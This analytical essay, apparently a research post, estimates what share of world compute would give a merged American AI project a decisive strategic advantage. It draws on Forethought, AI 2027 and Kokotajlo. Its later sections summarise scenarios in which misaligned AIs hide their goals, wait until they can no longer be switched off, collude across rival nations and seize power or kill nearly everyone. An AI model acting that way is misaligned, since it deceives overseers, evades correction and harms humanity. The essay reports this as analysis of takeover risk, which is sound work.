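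Only Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives explicit multiples for a decisive lead. It proposes a project led by the United States and other democracies. The project would pay for training runs, for example, 3 or 10 times as large as would otherwise happen, so that it was "decisively ahead" of its competitors. This lead is meant to give the project time to slow down or pause for a few months when AI becomes dangerous. The proposal doesn't explain why a multiple of 3 or 10 would provide enough time.

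It also gives the United States 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. These figures were chosen to make the plan acceptable to Washington, not because they mark a threshold for domination. All the founding members could shut the data centres down, partly to stop the United States from seizing them once the project succeeded.

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a plan to prevent anyone from getting such an advantage. The plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look*. The United States and China would agree to inspect each other's data centres.

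The scenario does not specify a decisive share, but it suggests that 1.5% would be too small. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that secretly trained AI on the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, partly because its share would fall as the world's stock grew. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million, a share of 0.25%.

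The same article gives an example in which the American economy grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years and "could easily crush its rival". This illustration doesn't calculate what it takes to win a war, and it again measures the whole economy.

### A head start

Kokotajlo (2019), who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could take over the world without doing more research than everyone else combined. He based this on military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

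If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead shrinks to between four months and three years. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could get this far ahead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everything its rivals published. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project could take over the world in this way, but he didn't give a figure for its share of compute.

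*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a key step in the original argument, the assumption that a project could keep its lead as progress sped up. If everyone discovers things ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead. If it makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, its lead will shrink quickly.

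This correction makes a project's share of research matter again, because a project that does more of the research itself loses less of its lead. Kokotajlo suggests in the review that a company doing 30% of the "strategically relevant" research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He doesn't derive the number, but it is the closest thing in this literature to a decisive share for one project.

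Doing 30% of the research could require much less than 30% of the compute. The largest American lab will use about 15% of the world's running compute at the end of 2026, but about 31% of what the five leading labs use. If those five do nearly all the important research, the largest may already meet Kokotajlo's test without a merger. Whether a lab meets the test therefore seems to depend heavily on which research counts. The fact that no lab looks able to take over the world now doesn't refute his figure, because it applies to the beginning of a period of much faster progress.

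One reader replied to the review that half of world GDP should be treated as an upper limit on what an AI would need to win. An AI with that much could probably win by ordinary military force, but new methods of persuasion or manipulation might let it win with far less. Treating the figure as an upper limit seems better than treating 49% as safe and 51% as decisive.

Kokotajlo's review also quotes Paul Christiano as agreeing that a major country could gain a technological lead over the others and easily win a war. Christiano's doubts were about smaller organisations such as companies. A national project has a state and its armed forces behind it, so his doubts apply less to a merged project than to a lab.

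### The merged projects against the yardsticks

The table uses the middle estimates for the end of 2026. The first three columns show American mergers of different sizes. The comparisons in the last row assume that China pools its compute too.

| | Largest lab plus half of the other four labs' compute | All five labs | All AI compute in the United States | Pooled China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's running compute | 31% | 47% | 72% | 5% |
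| More than half | No | Just short | Yes | No |
| 30% of the important research, if research follows compute | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training runs 3 times as large as without merging | No (2.1) | Barely (3.2) | Yes (4.8) | No (2.3) |
| Training runs 10 times as large | No | No | No | No |
| Compute compared with the largest foreign project | 6 times | 10 times | 15 times | One-third, or one-tenth if the five American labs merge |

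The American project comes near half only if it gets almost all of the five labs' compute, and it passes half only if it also takes chips from other companies. But the three points between 47% and half are not very important, because a project with 47% would need to get only 13% more out of each chip than everyone else to match their combined output. China, with 5%, would need to get 19 times as much out of each chip as everyone else.

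The advantage over China is much more secure. Even in the high estimate for China, its project would have only about as much compute as one leading American lab. That advantage could shrink. If China's share rises to about 15% by 2031, as Europe 2031 assumes, and the American share is a little under 70%, the advantage would be less than five to one even if each country pooled all its compute.

A lead in time is harder to put in the table, because a year's lead in compute doesn't mean a year's lead in technology. But a merger might make the most difference to this kind of lead. The top American labs are only zero to two months apart, so none has even the four-month lead at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. If they merged, the project's closest competitor would be Chinese. If Chinese labs were three to six months behind, the project's lead would be at the bottom of the range, which is enough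 only if progress is about 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 times as fast, the project would need a three-year lead.

### What happens in *AI 2027* after the merger

*AI 2027* describes what a project does with about half of the world's compute. By December 2027, OpenBrain has the other American companies' chips, but its AI is now only about as capable as its Chinese rival's because OpenBrain went back to a weaker and safer model. OpenBrain has five times as much compute as that rival, and strict security prevents either side from stealing much from the other.

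OpenBrain then "slowly gains a lead". In February 2028, its AI makes research 200 times as fast, while the Chinese AI makes research 150 times as fast. The scenario defines these multipliers relative to the same lab without AI, so they leave out the advantage OpenBrain gets from having five times the compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, that advantage alone makes OpenBrain 2.2 times as fast as the Chinese lab, and including the AI multipliers makes it about 3 times as fast.

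American cyberattacks also slow the Chinese project by 40%. If the figure of 150 doesn't include this slowdown, OpenBrain is about 5 times as fast as the Chinese project. "Slowly" is also relative, since it describes about two months in which each project does more than 20 years' worth of its ordinary research.

Even so, the United States can't simply dictate terms. China has considered going to war to prevent an American lead it could never overcome, and OpenBrain's own AI warns that racing to win could lead to war, possibly nuclear. The president decides to try to win outright anyway, and both countries build robots and weapons as fast as they can.

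The two AIs end the standoff in July 2028. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, secretly has its own goals and no loyalty to China. It offers a deal to OpenBrain's Safer-4. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 would get the rest, plus a few per cent more for letting Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. A public treaty hides the bargain, and both countries begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces the deal. Around 2030, a bloodless coup removes the Chinese government, and countries later join a world government under obvious American control.

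The United States comes to dominate the world only after the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, changes sides. Compute affects how the two AIs divide the gains. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to Beijing, the story would probably have needed a real compromise, a long standoff or a war. Kokotajlo and his colleagues seem to assume that five times the compute gives a strong bargaining position within months, but does not quickly remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They also assume that two AIs with different goals can make an agreement that neither can break.

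A story can show that a series of events fits together, but not how probable it is or how it would change with a different ratio of compute. Kokotajlo and his colleagues first wrote the ending in which AI takes over, then added this one to show how things could go better from roughly the same start. They call the research multipliers highly uncertain. The ratio matters because the real figures for late 2026 would give a fully merged American project ten times as much compute as China, not five. Running a model or a war game many times with different ratios would give better evidence about where a decisive advantage begins.

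### Better algorithms and stolen models

A country with fewer chips could catch up by using them better. In a 2026 post on American leadership in AI, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient, but says Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports the controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. But if the explanation is right, a lead in compute has so far produced a much smaller lead in AI.

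The AI Futures Project replies that research talent is worth less than it seems, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as much talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would hardly matter. This is too dismissive, because if every doubling of talent had the same proportional effect, that advantage would make research about 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The effect may be smaller, since part of the 25-fold gain comes from better researchers rather than more of them. The project's argument is stronger once AI does all the research, because chips then determine how many researchers each side has.

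A rival could erase a lead in a few hours by stealing a model. The US labs are vulnerable to spies, and Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones. Earlier in *AI 2027*, Chinese agents copy a model in 25 pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. But the thief still needs chips to run the model. With a tenth as many chips, China could run about a tenth as many copies, and its research would be roughly a third as fast if speed grows with the square root of compute. China would also have to repeat the theft to keep up.

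A very efficient new algorithm would be a bigger problem for any test based on compute. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers will probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small lab is unlikely to find such a method first. If the first reader is right, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could be dangerous, and controlling half of them would give no lasting protection.

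### Sabotage and attack

A government that expects another country to gain control of superintelligence through a merged project has a reason to disrupt that project first, through hacking, sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes and even war among the threats that countries could make against a purely American project.

These threats could cancel much of the advantage in compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, slowing a project by 40% has the same effect as removing 64% of its chips. An American lead of ten to one would then be equivalent to a lead of only about 3.6 to one.

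The attacker also takes risks, because the United States could retaliate and many of its data centres would survive a small strike. But a merger might increase the danger, because everyone would see that the race was nearly over. In *AI 2027*, concentrating the Chinese project in one place improves its security but creates a single point of failure. If several countries shared control of a project, as Forethought proposes, fewer of them would have a reason to attack it. A joint slowdown could also appeal to the weaker side, which would prefer an enforced tie to losing.

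### Factories, energy and weapons

Chips alone don't win a war, and China has plenty of electricity and an advantage in drones and humanoid robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that these advantages would look much less impressive if American AI were one or two years ahead and already superintelligent. The AI Futures Project thinks electricity won't hold the United States back much in 2027 or 2028, because chips will run short first, but it accepts that China would be in a strong position if the crucial period came in the 2030s.

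Designs from a superintelligent AI still have to be manufactured. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which converting a tenth of America's car factories could produce 100,000 robots a month. It predicts that an economy run entirely by robots would double in size about once a year. A country that began with more factories could keep an advantage for several doublings, unless its rival's designs were much better.

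Some military advantages may also appear suddenly instead of growing in proportion to compute. An OpenAI paper on international security discusses capabilities that overturn deterrence once they pass a certain threshold. In its hypothetical example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, so by 2040 the world would have a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Nuclear submarines are safe only while they are hard to find, and *AI 2027* suggests that a few thousand underwater drones might be enough to follow them all.

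Until someone can do that, nuclear weapons weaken Kokotajlo's comparison with earlier wars. A fleet of wooden ships could do little to a country with steel ones, but a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities even if its technology is 30 years behind. To survive the attempt, a project would therefore need a larger lead than his older examples suggest.

### If the AI acts for itself

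All these yardsticks measure what a group of people could do with an AI that obeys them. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might need a much smaller share of the world's compute, because people could give it the rest of what it needs. Kokotajlo's review points out that small organisations often gain control of large ones. A company with superhuman AI could take over a government through lobbying and political pressure, without fighting its army, and an AI could already have taken over the company.

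This happens in the other ending of *AI 2027*, where no merger takes place. OpenBrain had only about 20% of the world's compute shortly before the two endings divide. In December 2027 its misaligned model, Agent-5, might already be able to stage a coup, but people could still switch it off. It waits and makes itself useful, and officials give it control of OpenBrain's computers, then a role in the armed forces and the new robot factories. Agent-5 later makes a deal with the equally disloyal Chinese AI, and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills nearly everyone.

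A merger could make such a takeover easier by running one AI on nearly half of the world's chips and removing the rival labs that might notice something was wrong. It could also give the developers more time for safety work, if the race against other American labs had made them hurry. In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson think such a project would not greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, partly because racing with China would probably intensify.

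For this danger, who owns the chips matters less than which AIs run on them. The treaty in *AI 2027* becomes very hard to break once a "supermajority" of American and Chinese chips run the AI that the two countries' AIs designed together. No single country or company needs to own that many chips, because the two AIs only have to persuade the chips' owners to install the new one.
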